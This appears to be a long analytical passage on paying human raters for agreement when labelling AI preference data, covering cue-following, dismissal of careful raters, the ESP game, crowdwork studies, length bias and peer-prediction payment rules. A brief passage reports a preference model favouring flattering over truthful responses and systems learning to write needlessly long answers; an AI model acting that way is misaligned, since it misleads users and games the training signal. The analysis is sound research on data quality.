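Raters earn slightly more when nobody checks (1 against 0.98), but the buyer gets wrong labels on a tenth of the items. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016), a paper by Liu and Chen on using output agreement to elicit effort, acknowledges a related problem, that workers can all earn more by colluding on uninformative answers. Following the cue is informative, since it is right 90% of the time, but it requires no collusion because raters only have to notice the same cue.

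Paying more for a match lowers the threshold, but never below 50%. With ten times the pay, the cost of checking falls to 0.002 of the pay for a match, and the threshold drops from 60% to 51%. When the cue is misleading and fewer than half of the peers check, a rater who already knows the right answer does better to report the cue instead. If 30% of peers check (q = 0.3), reporting the misleading cue matches a peer 70% of the time, compared with 30% for reporting the truth. At the original pay, when between 50% and 60% of peers check, a rater who already knows the truth does better to report it, but one who doesn't know it does better not to check.

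Matching rewards are less able to encourage checking when the cue is more reliable. If the cue were right on 98% of items, checking would raise the match rate by at most 2 points, even if every peer checked, and the effort of checking would cancel out that gain. But raters often have some idea of which items look suspicious. If all the misleading cues fell in a recognisable half of the items, the cue would be right on 80% of that half, and checking those items would be worthwhile once peers checked more than 55% of them.

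Scoring raters against a majority instead of a single peer widens the gap between checkers and cue-followers, whichever group is ahead. At q = 0.3, switching from one peer to the majority of five lowers a checker's match rate from 93% to 91.6% and raises a cue-follower's from 97% to 98.4%.

### Losing the raters who check

In the example so far, raters change what they do because of how they expect to be paid. A supplier that dismisses people with low scores can get the same result through selection, even if no rater changes anything. This matters because raters can't respond to a scoring rule they don't know about, but can still lose their jobs because of it. Many raters aren't sure how their employer scores them, including most of those in the survey by the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity.

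Suppose 30 out of 100 raters always check and 70 never do, out of habit. A randomly chosen peer then checks with probability 0.3, as before. Checkers match on 93% of items and cue-followers on 97%, so a supplier that keeps only raters who match at least 95% of the time will tend to remove the checkers.

Each score is noisy, though, with a standard deviation on 100 items of about 2.6 percentage points for a checker and 1.7 for a cue-follower. A checker has a 71% chance of scoring below the 95% floor, and a cue-follower about 8%, so the first review removes roughly 21 of the 30 checkers and 6 of the 70 cue-followers. Losing checkers also lowers q, which reduces the remaining checkers' expected match rate, and 88% of them fall below the floor in the second review.

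| | Checkers left | Cue-followers left | Agreement between two random raters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 30 | 70 | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| After one review | 9 | 64 | 97.9% | 91.2% |
| After two reviews | 1 | 64 | 99.7% | 90.2% |

A manager who watched only agreement would see steady improvement. Even if the supplier replaced everyone it removed after the first review, and 30% of the new hires were checkers, the share of checkers would fall from 30% to about 17%.

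Selection can also help the buyer. If 80% of raters check, one review with the same floor removes about 82% of the cue-followers and fewer than 2% of the checkers. The two groups match equally often at q = 0.5, and above that a review dismisses a larger share of cue-followers than of checkers. But pay for matching doesn't make checking worth the effort until q exceeds 0.6. If 55% of raters check, a review would tend to keep the checkers even though each of them would be better off per item following the cue.

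Real preference data are much noisier than this, and a 95% floor would remove nearly everyone. Suppose each rater, after deciding, gives the opposite answer 15% of the time because of a slip or a difference in taste. At q = 0.3, the match rates become 71% for checkers and 73% for cue-followers, close to the 73% agreement reported for InstructGPT's raters. The gap has shrunk to 2 points, while the standard deviation of a score on 100 items is about 4.5 points, so a given checker would score below a given cue-follower only about six times in ten. Selection would be slow and remove many people by chance, but would still remove more checkers than cue-followers.

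Keynes described a similar pressure on fund managers. An investor who ignores the crowd and buys for the long term looks rash to the committee or board. Success only confirms that impression, and a short-term loss is judged harshly. He concluded that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". If all the raters follow the same misleading cue on an item, they will all be wrong, and their match rates won't show it.

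### When agreement does indicate accuracy

Buyers still have a good reason to reward agreement. *Carrot and Stick*, a presentation by Chen, Feng and Yu on collecting comparisons such as those between AI responses, notes that under equal pay people can submit random answers with no effort. Output agreement catches this easily. In the running example, someone who clicks at random matches half the time, whatever the peers do, and would fail almost any sensible cut-off. Flat pay does leave conscientious checkers better off, since they lose only the 0.02 cost of checking, whereas under pay for matching at q = 0.3 they lose 0.06 compared with following the cue.

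Agreement can also identify skill among people who are all trying. Suppose raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. If a rater is right with probability p and a peer with probability m, the rater's match rate is:

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m) = (1 − m) + p(2m − 1)

If peers are right more than half the time, more accurate raters match them more often. When peers are right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time matches them on 74% of items, and one who is right 80% matches on 68%. Liu and Chen say that buyers often use output agreement when the majority holds the correct answer.

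The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he assumed that voters choose between two options, that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that whether one voter is right doesn't depend on whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84% of the time.

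*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing any true answers. The method, designed for medical records, starts with a provisional guess of the truth for each case, which can be the majority answer. It then estimates how often each observer departs from those guesses and revises the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable observers. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This is fairer than a raw match rate because an accurate minority can outweigh a careless majority, so long as the errors are independent.

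Raters can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even secret votes can be correlated, because voters share evidence, concepts and conditions such as noise or heat. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes are not independent because they all see the same evidence. If it is misleading, they can all be wrong at once. Surface cues can mislead raters in the same way.

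With q = 0.3, each rater in the running example is right on 93% of items, easily meeting Condorcet's requirement on average. If their errors were independent, adding raters would soon make the majority almost infallible. But on the tenth of items where the cue misleads, each rater is right only 30% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely:

| Raters voting | Majority correct if errors were independent | Majority correct with the shared cue |
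|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 92.2% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 90.8% |

With a very large panel, the second figure would fall to 90%, the accuracy of the cue alone, so paying for more raters would make the labels slightly worse.

Dawid and Skene's method has trouble with the same items. Suppose it receives answers from two cue-followers, who always agree, and one checker, who disagrees with them on 10% of items. If each cue-follower were wrong on 10% of items independently, they would disagree with each other on 18%. Since they never disagree, the method estimates that the cue-followers make no mistakes and the checker is wrong 10% of the time, when in fact the cue-followers are wrong 10% of the time and the checker makes no mistakes.

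Walter and Irwig (1988) review such methods in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. In their medical example, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. If the readers' errors were independent, reader 2 missed an estimated 36% of cases of pleural thickening, while the others missed 24% and 25%. Reader 2 also had more false positives. Walter and Irwig say that reader 2 may be less accurate or may be using a different diagnostic strategy, but that readers 1 and 3 making the same errors could also explain the results. More generally, they warn that observers who agree least with the majority "are not necessarily any less accurate".

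With three readers, the method estimates seven quantities from seven independent counts, which leaves no spare counts for testing whether the readers' errors are independent. A fourth reader makes a test possible. But suppose a supplier has two cue-followers and two checkers, who split two against two on 10% of items. A test could show that their errors aren't independent, but the readers' answers would look the same if the two pairs swapped places, so someone would have to look up the correct answers to find out which pair was right.

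## What is known about how raters respond

The example in the previous section assumes that raters change their answers when pay depends on matching, and that they notice the same surface cues, which sometimes point to the wrong response. Either assumption could be true without the other. If raters ignored the payment rule, paying them to match wouldn't make a shared cue mislead them more than it does under flat pay. If they cared about pay but each noticed different cues, following a cue wouldn't help them match. Most of the evidence on the first assumption comes from a picture-labeling game and paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. The evidence on the second comes mainly from records of which chatbot responses people preferred.

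### Labels that a program could guess

Von Ahn and Dabbish's ESP game rewarded output agreement with points, not money. Jain and Parkes (2013) describe the game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*. The software paired strangers, who couldn't communicate, and gave each pair two and a half minutes to label 15 pictures. The first word that both players typed became the picture's label, and every label earned the same number of points. Pairs got bonus points for labeling 5, 10 and 15 pictures, and a scoreboard listed the best players. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played and produced over 50 million labels.

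Many pictures also came with a list of taboo words that players couldn't use. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), these were usually the picture's most frequent labels, and banning them made the game harder and led players to use more interesting words.

*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) examined the labels that players of Google's version of the game had agreed on for about 14,500 pictures. Players favored generic words such as "building" over specific ones such as "terraced house". More than a tenth of the labels were colors. Of the 496 pictures labeled "guy", 81% also had the label "man". These labels were correct, but a search engine that already finds 150 million pictures for "car" gains little from one more. In the paper's example, when a player recognizes an oak, the partner is much more likely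 to type "tree", "leaves" or "green" than "oak".

To find out how predictable the labels were, they wrote a program that played the game using only the taboo words, without the pictures. It chose words by combining how common each word was as a label with how often the taboo words had come before it on other pictures. In one game the taboo words were "car" and "suv". The program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

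In 205 test games, the program matched its human partner on 69% of the 1,335 pictures, and on 81% of the 1,105 that had at least one taboo word. It typed about four words per picture, slightly faster than people. The matching word was usually the second or third the human typed, so the program didn't need partners who typed everything they could think of.

Robertson and colleagues' conclusion that players need no understanding of the picture to agree on labels is a little too strong. Their two percentages imply that the program matched on only about 11% of the 230 pictures without taboo words. It did well on the others because earlier players had looked at them and left words it could use. Someone who hasn't looked at an item usually can't match unless they know what previous raters said. The closest equivalent for preference comparisons would be a script that measured the length of both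 responses without reading them.

It's also unclear how far the scoring caused players to choose common words. Robertson and colleagues measured how improbable each human suggestion was under their model, in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. Players' first suggestions averaged 8.7 bits and their fifth and later ones 11.7, so the later words were about eight times less probable. Players trying to match quickly would produce this pattern, but so might people paid to describe the picture well, because a common word like "tree" is the first that comes to mind. Telling these explanations apart would require a group of players who got points for something else.

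### Points for rarer words

Jain and Parkes modeled the game to see whether sensible players would settle on common words. In their model, a player first chooses how much effort to make. With low effort, the player thinks only of the most common words that fit the picture, and with high effort, of words from the whole range. The player then decides what order to type them in.

If every match earns the same and players want to match early, typing the most common words first is an equilibrium. Any word that both players have thought of will eventually produce a match, so each does best to start with the words the other is most likely to have thought of. Low effort by both players is also part of an equilibrium, unless all words are equally common. In the real game, a pair that wanted to label all 15 pictures had ten seconds for each. Robertson and colleagues report that people took about five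 seconds per word, which left time for roughly two words per picture.

Low effort is also the best reply to a partner who makes a high effort but types common words first. This is worse for the buyer than the earlier example, where checking becomes worthwhile once more than 60% of peers check. Everyone who checks reaches the same answer, but two players who think harder about a picture each come up with more words, which may not match.

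If players care more about matching on rare words than about speed, the equilibrium changes and they do best to type the rarest words first, since they can still try common words later if the rare ones fail. Jain and Parkes also found that high effort by both players can be an equilibrium under some scoring rules. When word frequencies roughly follow the pattern of ordinary English, adding a fixed number of points for each step down the list from common to rare is enough to achieve this.

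Google tried something like this, giving between 50 and 150 points per label depending on how specific it was. Robertson and colleagues thought the range was too narrow. If a partner has a 60% chance of typing "tree" and a 15% chance of typing "oak", then even at 50 points for "tree" and 150 for "oak", "tree" is worth 30 points on average and "oak" only 22.5. Google's points were also only weakly related to how rare a word was. When Robertson and colleagues had their program play for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time.

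They suggested awarding points in proportion to how surprising a label is, measured in bits. But by their figures, a player's fifth and later suggestions would earn only about a third more than the first, despite being eight times less probable. Another of their proposals, which might work better, would let a specific term such as "frigate bird" match immediately but count "black" only after ten seconds. They left testing such schemes to future research.

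One paper gives a theory in which output agreement favors answers that are easy to predict, and the other reports data that fit the theory. Neither compares people under different payment rules.

### A bonus for matching the majority

In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (2015), Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert compared Mechanical Turk workers who were offered a bonus for agreeing with others with workers who were not. They collected 68,000 answers under 34 combinations of task, pay, screening and training, with 40 workers per combination each judging 50 items. They told workers in some groups that their pay would double if their answers closely matched the most common answers of 39 others. The other groups had no bonus, or a bonus for something else.

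In the first experiment, workers estimated the number of people in a photograph, rated how positive or negative a tweet was, or picked out the word that didn't belong in a list. Every question had five possible answers, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Some groups had to pass a reading test, some were trained in the task, some did both, and some did neither. The researchers counted how often workers gave the crowd's most common answer and how often they gave the expert answer. The "expert" answer was the correct category for the photographs and the word a computer had inserted for the word lists.

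Mitra and colleagues report that screening and training workers improved quality on the tasks they studied. Paying workers a bonus for matching the majority improved quality only in the simplest condition, and the effect became negligible once workers had been screened or trained.

The second experiment is more relevant to AI responses because the right answer was harder to see. Workers rated the credibility of tweets about news events, and the researchers compared their answers with those of three university librarians. All workers passed the reading test and the training. The researchers then divided them into four groups:

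| Group | What workers did or were paid for | Match with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Majority bonus | A bonus for giving the most common answer | Highest |
| Competition | A bonus if other workers found their answer and explanation the most plausible | Middle |
| Review | No bonus; workers picked the most plausible of the competition group's answers and explanations | Middle |
| Bayesian truth serum | A better chance of a bonus for answers that were "surprisingly common" | Lowest |

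The Bayesian truth serum is a peer prediction rule that asks workers to predict their peers' answers as well as give their own. The four groups differed significantly in how often they matched the crowd, but not in how often they matched the librarians.

The result is consistent with the majority bonus having produced conformity without accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. One reason is that the majority bonus paid people to match the crowd, while the truth serum group was told to give answers that were more common than people would predict, which needn't be the most common ones. Mitra and colleagues call the majority bonus the winning strategy, but it had a built-in advantage on the only measure where it won.

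The librarians' ratings also make it hard to detect a gain in accuracy, because they correlated only moderately with the crowd's answers, at 0.4 to 0.45. The reported test statistic implies that the four groups' rates of matching the crowd typically differed from their average by about 5 percentage points. If the crowd's favorite answer was also the librarians' on half of the tweets, a bonus that moved 5% of answers to the crowd's favorite would raise the match with the librarians by at most 2.5 points. That is less than the margin of error on a difference between two groups, which is about 3 points with about 2,000 answers in each group.

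The real margin of error is wider, because the tests treat a worker's 50 answers as if they came from 50 people. This experiment also can't show whether workers matched the crowd more because they guessed what others would say or because they read more carefully and made fewer mistakes.

The second experiment also doesn't compare a majority bonus with flat pay. The only group without a bonus did a different job, choosing among earlier answers. The researchers included this job partly to discover "whether the crowd has gone astray". A cleaner test would give two groups the same tweets, offer only one group a bonus for matching the majority, and include some tweets whose obvious reading is known to be wrong.

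Mitra and colleagues also contrast their result with an earlier Mechanical Turk experiment in which the Bayesian truth serum did well. The tasks in that experiment also had a 20% chance of a correct guess, and its best group, which used the truth serum, was right about 40% of the time. In the 2015 study, workers on the three harder tasks were right 55–80% of the time even without special treatment. The results may differ because the truth serum makes people think harder about a task, which helps less if they have already been trained. Mitra and colleagues themselves emphasise that Mechanical Turk's workforce had improved, as Amazon had begun checking workers' identities.

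### Answers that everyone can see

Whether paying raters to match each other improves their work probably depends on how easy the right answer is to see. Each of Mitra and colleagues' photographs showed no people, about 2 to 7, 20 to 70, 200 to 700, or more than 2,000. These categories are so far apart that anyone who looks will usually pick the right one. The easiest way to match 39 other people is to look at the photograph, so a matching bonus pays raters to do what the buyer wants.

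To judge whether a tweet is credible, a worker can spend time checking whether the event happened or go by how the tweet reads. Other workers see the same wording, so a quick impression may well match theirs. In terms of the earlier example, the tweets are closer to a task where most peers follow the cue, while the photographs are a task where checking takes almost no effort and nearly everyone does it.

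The ESP game combined both kinds of task. Players correctly agreed on "tree", which everyone could see, but the scoring gave them no reason to enter "oak", which required knowledge that a partner might lack. Counting only wrong labels would not have revealed this problem.

Comparisons of AI responses differ in how much work they take to judge. If a user asks for a poem in French and one response is in English, any rater who glances at both will see it. If two responses give different dates for a treaty, a rater has to look the date up. A study that used only comparisons like the first would probably find that paying raters for agreement works well, but a buyer could learn little from it about comparisons like the second.

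### Guessing what the requester wants

Interviews and surveys of workers provide another kind of evidence, though much of it concerns requesters rather than peers. Munir, Mah and colleagues (*The Consensus Trap*, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, selected from almost 31,000 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They use the term "performative alignment" for when workers hide their own view of an item and try to guess what the requester wants, for fear of not being paid.

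This may be less well documented than the number of papers suggests. Munir and colleagues cite three papers for the central claim, that workers in the Global South suppress their own cultural views under threat of non-payment. The claim is plausible and fits the Venezuelan worker's account of the hate speech task described earlier, but a review like this can't show how many workers behave this way or how many of their answers change.

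Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) also report, in *Whose Ground Truth?*, a survey of the literature, that workers tend to see requesters as better informed because the requesters supplied the data and the categories. When an item is ambiguous, workers therefore try to judge it from the requester's standpoint, often without knowing much about what the data are for. Their fear of losing pay has some basis. Denton and colleagues cite research Berg published in 2015, in which 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, often because the instructions were unclear.

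Guessing what a requester wants can lead to a different answer from guessing what peers will say. A requester who is a doctor may want the answer that most raters would miss, and a worker who guesses it correctly will then disagree with the majority. But if the requester judges work by how well it matches the majority, the two guesses become the same. A worker who has learned to suppress a personal view for one requester would presumably do the same for a score based on peers, though the review doesn't test this.

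Munir and colleagues address more directly who gets the work. They say that annotators are currently judged on past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters, which is the kind of selection that removed most of the checkers in the earlier example. They also argue that high scores on measures such as Krippendorff's alpha require "eliminating divergent annotators or labels". This is an exaggeration, because clearer instructions can raise alpha without removing anyone, though removing people is often quicker than rewriting a manual.

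The review also reports that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised data, which is evidence against the assumption that raters simply want more pay for less work. If a buyer's raters care about the work as these volunteers do, the greater danger is dismissing them for disagreeing.

Raters also disagree for reasons other than effort. The review describes a study in which changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. If a panel consists mostly of one group, members of another can get low match rates even when everyone works carefully. Munir and colleagues favor having raters discuss hard items and record their reasons, which they say improves accuracy. The recorded reasons let a later reader see whether someone changed their mind because of an argument, which the consensus meetings that one rater described at GlobalLogic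 didn't.

### Length, tone and agreement

The second assumption is specific to AI responses. Shared cues cause the problem in the earlier example only if raters prefer responses with a certain feature, do so on the same items, and keep doing so when the response is wrong. Length is the easiest feature to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on biases in reward models, reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among the "chosen" responses in preference datasets.

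The difference in length can be small, however. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in one set of human preference data averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940, with medians of 739 and 716. Longer responses were slightly more likely to be chosen, but length alone couldn't separate chosen responses from rejected ones, and neither could politeness or a positive tone.

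The average gap could be small even if raters always chose the longer response, provided the two responses in most pairs were about the same length. Raters might also prefer long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, and these preferences would partly cancel out in the average. Still, the figures give little reason to think that most raters rely on length most of the time.

A weak preference for length also can't explain why raters agree as often as they do. Suppose each rater picks the longer response 55% of the time and their choices are otherwise unrelated. Two of them would agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. To reach the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters through length alone, each would have to pick the longer response about 84% of the time. Raters must therefore agree for other reasons too, which may include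 other surface cues and the quality of the responses.

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer response, since it may contain a step or a warning that the shorter one leaves out. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length, one of which balances the lengths in the training data. Both methods made the reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people favored the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. So at least some of the preference for length reflected what people wanted, or thought they wanted.

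Researchers have measured the effects of tone and formatting less. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people ask questions and compare chatbots' answers. It warns that users may prefer responses that are longer, more confident, more conversational or have more emojis to concise or cautious ones that are equally informative. Some users may not read both responses carefully. A response that appears faster may also seem more reliable.

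These are cautions about possible bias among members of the public who vote for free. Paid raters have instructions and may face reviews, which could make them more careful, but they also have a reason to hurry. *compar:IA* adds that many such effects reflect ordinary human judgment rather than annotation errors, which makes them hard to remove during data collection.

Agreement with the user is a more worrying cue, because it can conflict with the truth. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which one of the best predictors of people's preferences was whether a response matched the user's beliefs. If a user writes that a medicine is safe during pregnancy, every rater who reads the prompt can see which response agrees, but checking whether the user is right takes more work. The same research found a preference model, trained on people's choices, that favored flattering responses over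 truthful ones. This doesn't show how often the people themselves chose the false response.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that training with human feedback can greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the data. The formula in the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose that a response which is 100 words longer, and otherwise no better, wins 52% of comparisons. The reward model would fit this by scoring the longer response 0.08 higher. If it adds the same amount for every further 100 words, it scores a response that is 1,000 words longer 0.8 higher and predicts that it will win 69% of the time. The AI system then learns to write long answers, even if raters never saw a pair that differed so much in length and wouldn't have liked the longer response.

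This amplification doesn't depend on how raters are paid. But because of it, a payment rule that made raters only slightly more inclined to follow a cue could affect the finished system more than it affected the raters' own accuracy.

### Asking a chatbot

Raters can now also use AI to reach the same answer easily without checking. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports for the technology news site 404 Media that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three people on such projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One of the three said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught".

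Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

The article doesn't report any measure of agreement between these contractors, or how many of them used the same chatbot. But a shared chatbot would act much like a surface cue, because raters who paste the same pair of responses into it will often get the same verdict, even when it's wrong. The verdict may also reflect known biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that language models used as judges tend to favor wordy responses, as people do, though not in the same way.

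Suppose half the raters in a large pool submit the verdicts of a chatbot that is right on 70% of comparisons and gives every rater the same verdict on a given comparison. The other half judge for themselves and are right on 80%, with independent errors. The table also includes one rater who clicks at random and one who judges as well as the independent half but deliberately picks the response they think is worse.

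| Rater | Correct answers | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the chatbot | 70% | 81% |
| Judges independently | 80% | 65% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Deliberately picks the worse response | 20% | 35% |

The chatbot users make 50% more mistakes than the independent raters but score 16 points higher on agreement. They start to match their peers more often than the independent raters do once about 14% of raters use the chatbot. In practice, chatbots can give different verdicts when the question is reworded or the responses are swapped, which would reduce the advantage. A chatbot could also be more accurate than the raters, so that its users improve the labels, but a high match rate wouldn't show whether this had happened.

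Buyers may find it hard to detect raters' use of AI in preference comparisons. According to Cox, reviewers of contractors' work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Under the internal rules, reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not use AI detection software, which is described there as unreliable, or explain their suspicions to the contractor. Reviewers can examine the text of a written critique, but a choice between A and B leaves them little to go on except speed, and a rater can wait before clicking.

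Some buyers show raters a model's suggested label. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from writing labels to checking labels that a model has produced. Workers who check labels this way are considerably more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to reject it. Raters who all see the same suggestion can then agree without breaking any rules.

A fourth contractor whom Cox interviewed, who had worked on models for several companies, described sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst output to sabotage the training. Such a rater would be near the bottom of the table above.

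## How peer prediction pays for informative answers

Raters paid for matching can earn less by answering honestly, even when every rater is trying. In the earlier example, 10% of comments were abusive, and raters recognised 70% of those but also saw abuse in 5% of the harmless ones. They earned more by always answering "not abusive" than by answering honestly. Peer prediction rules also compare raters with each other, but they score an answer by what it reveals about a peer's answer.

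From the same figures, the chance that a peer answers "abusive" depends on what the rater knows:

| What the rater knows | Chance that a peer answers "abusive" |
|---|---|
| Thinks the comment is abusive | 44.6% |
| Thinks it is harmless | 7.2% |
| Hasn't read it | 11.5% |

The peer's most likely answer is "not abusive" in every row. But a peer is almost four times as likely to answer "abusive" if the rater thinks so too (44.6% against 11.5%), and peer prediction bases its payments on that difference.

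Economists call a payment rule "truthful" if raters earn the most on average by reporting their own signals when everyone else does the same. "Truthful" here means honest, so a truthful report can still be wrong.

### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to whatever then happened. The rule is strictly proper if forecasters earn most on average by stating the probability they actually believe, and less by stating any other. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. One simple rule pays the stated probability of the weather that occurs. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of that probability:

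| Stated chance of rain | Average pay, simple rule | Average pay, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | minus infinity |

The simple rule rewards false certainty, while the logarithmic rule pays most for saying 70%. The quadratic and spherical rules are also strictly proper. The quadratic rule pays twice the probability given to the outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. The spherical rule pays the probability given to the outcome divided by the square root of that sum of squares.

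Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, showed how to use such rules when nobody will ever learn the right answer. Raters don't state a forecast in their method. They only give an answer, from which the buyer calculates the probability of each answer a chosen peer might give. The buyer then scores that forecast against the peer's actual answer. With the logarithmic rule:

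Score = ln P(peer's answer | rater's answer)

If a rater answers "abusive", the buyer forecasts a 44.6% chance that the peer will too. The rater scores ln 0.446 = −0.81 if the peer does and ln 0.554 = −0.59 if not. If the rater answers "not abusive", the forecast is 7.2%, and the scores are −2.63 and −0.07. The average scores are:

| | Answers "abusive" | Answers "not abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the comment is abusive | −0.69 | −1.21 |
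| Thinks it is harmless | −0.61 | −0.26 |

In both rows, the rater now earns more by answering honestly. They don't have to calculate anything, because the buyer makes the forecast that an honest answer justifies, and a proper scoring rule pays the most for that forecast.

Miller and colleagues were thinking of online reviews, such as those on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. In their example, an honest report scores slightly higher (−0.69) than a false one (−0.75).

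To avoid negative payments and compensate raters for their effort, buyers can multiply every score by the same positive number and add a constant without removing the incentive to be honest. In the comment example, a rater who answers "not abusive" without reading averages −0.37, while one who reads and answers honestly averages −0.31. If the effort of reading a comment is worth 3 cents, the buyer has to pay about 50 cents a point to make reading worthwhile.

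For this to work, the buyer must know how common each signal is and how closely two raters' signals are related. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past reviews. Different signals must also lead to different forecasts about the peer, a condition they call stochastic relevance. The raters must care about average pay and expect the peer to be honest.

It is also an equilibrium for everyone to answer "not abusive" without reading. Each rater then scores −0.07 on every comment, compared with an average of −0.31 when all are honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that earlier work had found the same weakness in peer-prediction methods of this type. Always answering "good" and always answering "bad" were both equilibria, and at least one paid more than honesty.

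### Answers more common than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the buyer to know these probabilities. Raters, like the truth serum group in Mitra and colleagues' experiment, also predict what percentage of the others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as:

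Score = ln (actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 30% of raters say a response is wrong, and everyone had predicted 15%. "Wrong" then scores ln(0.30 / 0.15) = 0.69. "Right" is the majority answer at 70%, but everyone had predicted 85%, so it scores ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than people expected.

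The full rule also pays for accurate predictions. In its basic form, it gives each rater the sum, over all the answers, of the actual share times ln (predicted share / actual share). A perfect prediction scores zero. In this example, everyone loses 0.07 on predictions and gains an average of 0.07 from answers, so the group's total is zero.

Honesty should pay because people expect their own true answer to turn out more common than predicted. Weaver and Prelec illustrate this with a survey question about exaggerating tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to think it more common than scrupulous people do, and both groups know this. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the scrupulous people's lower guesses to pull the average prediction below the actual share of "yes" answers. Scrupulous people likewise expect "no" to be more common than predicted.

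The abusive comments work the same way if the group is large. Raters who think a comment is abusive predict that 45% will say so, and those who think it harmless predict 7%. There are two cases:

- If the comment is abusive, 70% say so. The geometric mean of the predictions is only 26%, so "abusive" scores 1.00.
- If the comment is harmless, 5% call it abusive against a prediction of 8%, so "abusive" scores −0.46.

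A rater who thinks the comment is abusive is right 61% of the time. That rater averages 0.43 by answering "abusive" and would average −0.45 by answering "not abusive".

The proof assumes that raters start with the same beliefs and update them correctly, so that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction. It also assumes a sample large enough that one person's answer barely changes the share of raters giving each answer. Weaver and Prelec doubt that either assumption holds in a real survey. They say that like-minded people's predictions vary considerably. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the guarantee requires many raters per item, which is impractical for crowdsourced work. Predictions also take time, so a supplier would have to pay for at least two questions per item.

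The peer truth serum avoids asking for predictions by using a publicly known base rate. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe its payment:

Payment = 1 / R(x) if both raters answer x, and 0 if their answers differ

R(x) is how often raters normally give answer x. In the comment example, a match on "abusive" pays 1 / 0.115 = 8.70 and a match on "not abusive" pays 1 / 0.885 = 1.13. A rater who thinks a comment is abusive earns 0.446 × 8.70 = 3.88 on average by saying so and 0.554 × 1.13 = 0.63 by answering "not abusive". Someone who answers without reading averages exactly 1 with either answer, because the higher pay for a rare answer makes up for the lower chance of a match.

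Honesty pays only if a peer is more likely to give each answer when the rater's own signal matches it than when the rater has any other signal. The comment example meets this condition but not the stricter one for output agreement.

The payment also depends on whether the buyer updates R. If every rater switches to answering "abusive", their answers will always match. They will then earn 8.70 per comment if the buyer keeps R at 11.5%, but only 1 if the buyer updates it to 100%.

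### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

With many items, a buyer can tell useful agreement from empty agreement by comparing a rater's answer on one item with a peer's answer on another. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this idea for questions with two possible answers. They subtract the agreement that the two raters' answers to other items would lead one to expect. A simple version, for items 1 and 2, is:

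Score = [1 if the rater's answer to item 1 equals the peer's answer to item 1] − [1 if the rater's answer to item 1 equals the peer's answer to item 2]

Suppose raters compare responses shown on the left and right. A rater who always answers "left" matches the peer equally often on the same item and on a different one, so the two terms cancel on average. If both raters always answer "left", the score is always 1 − 1 = 0.

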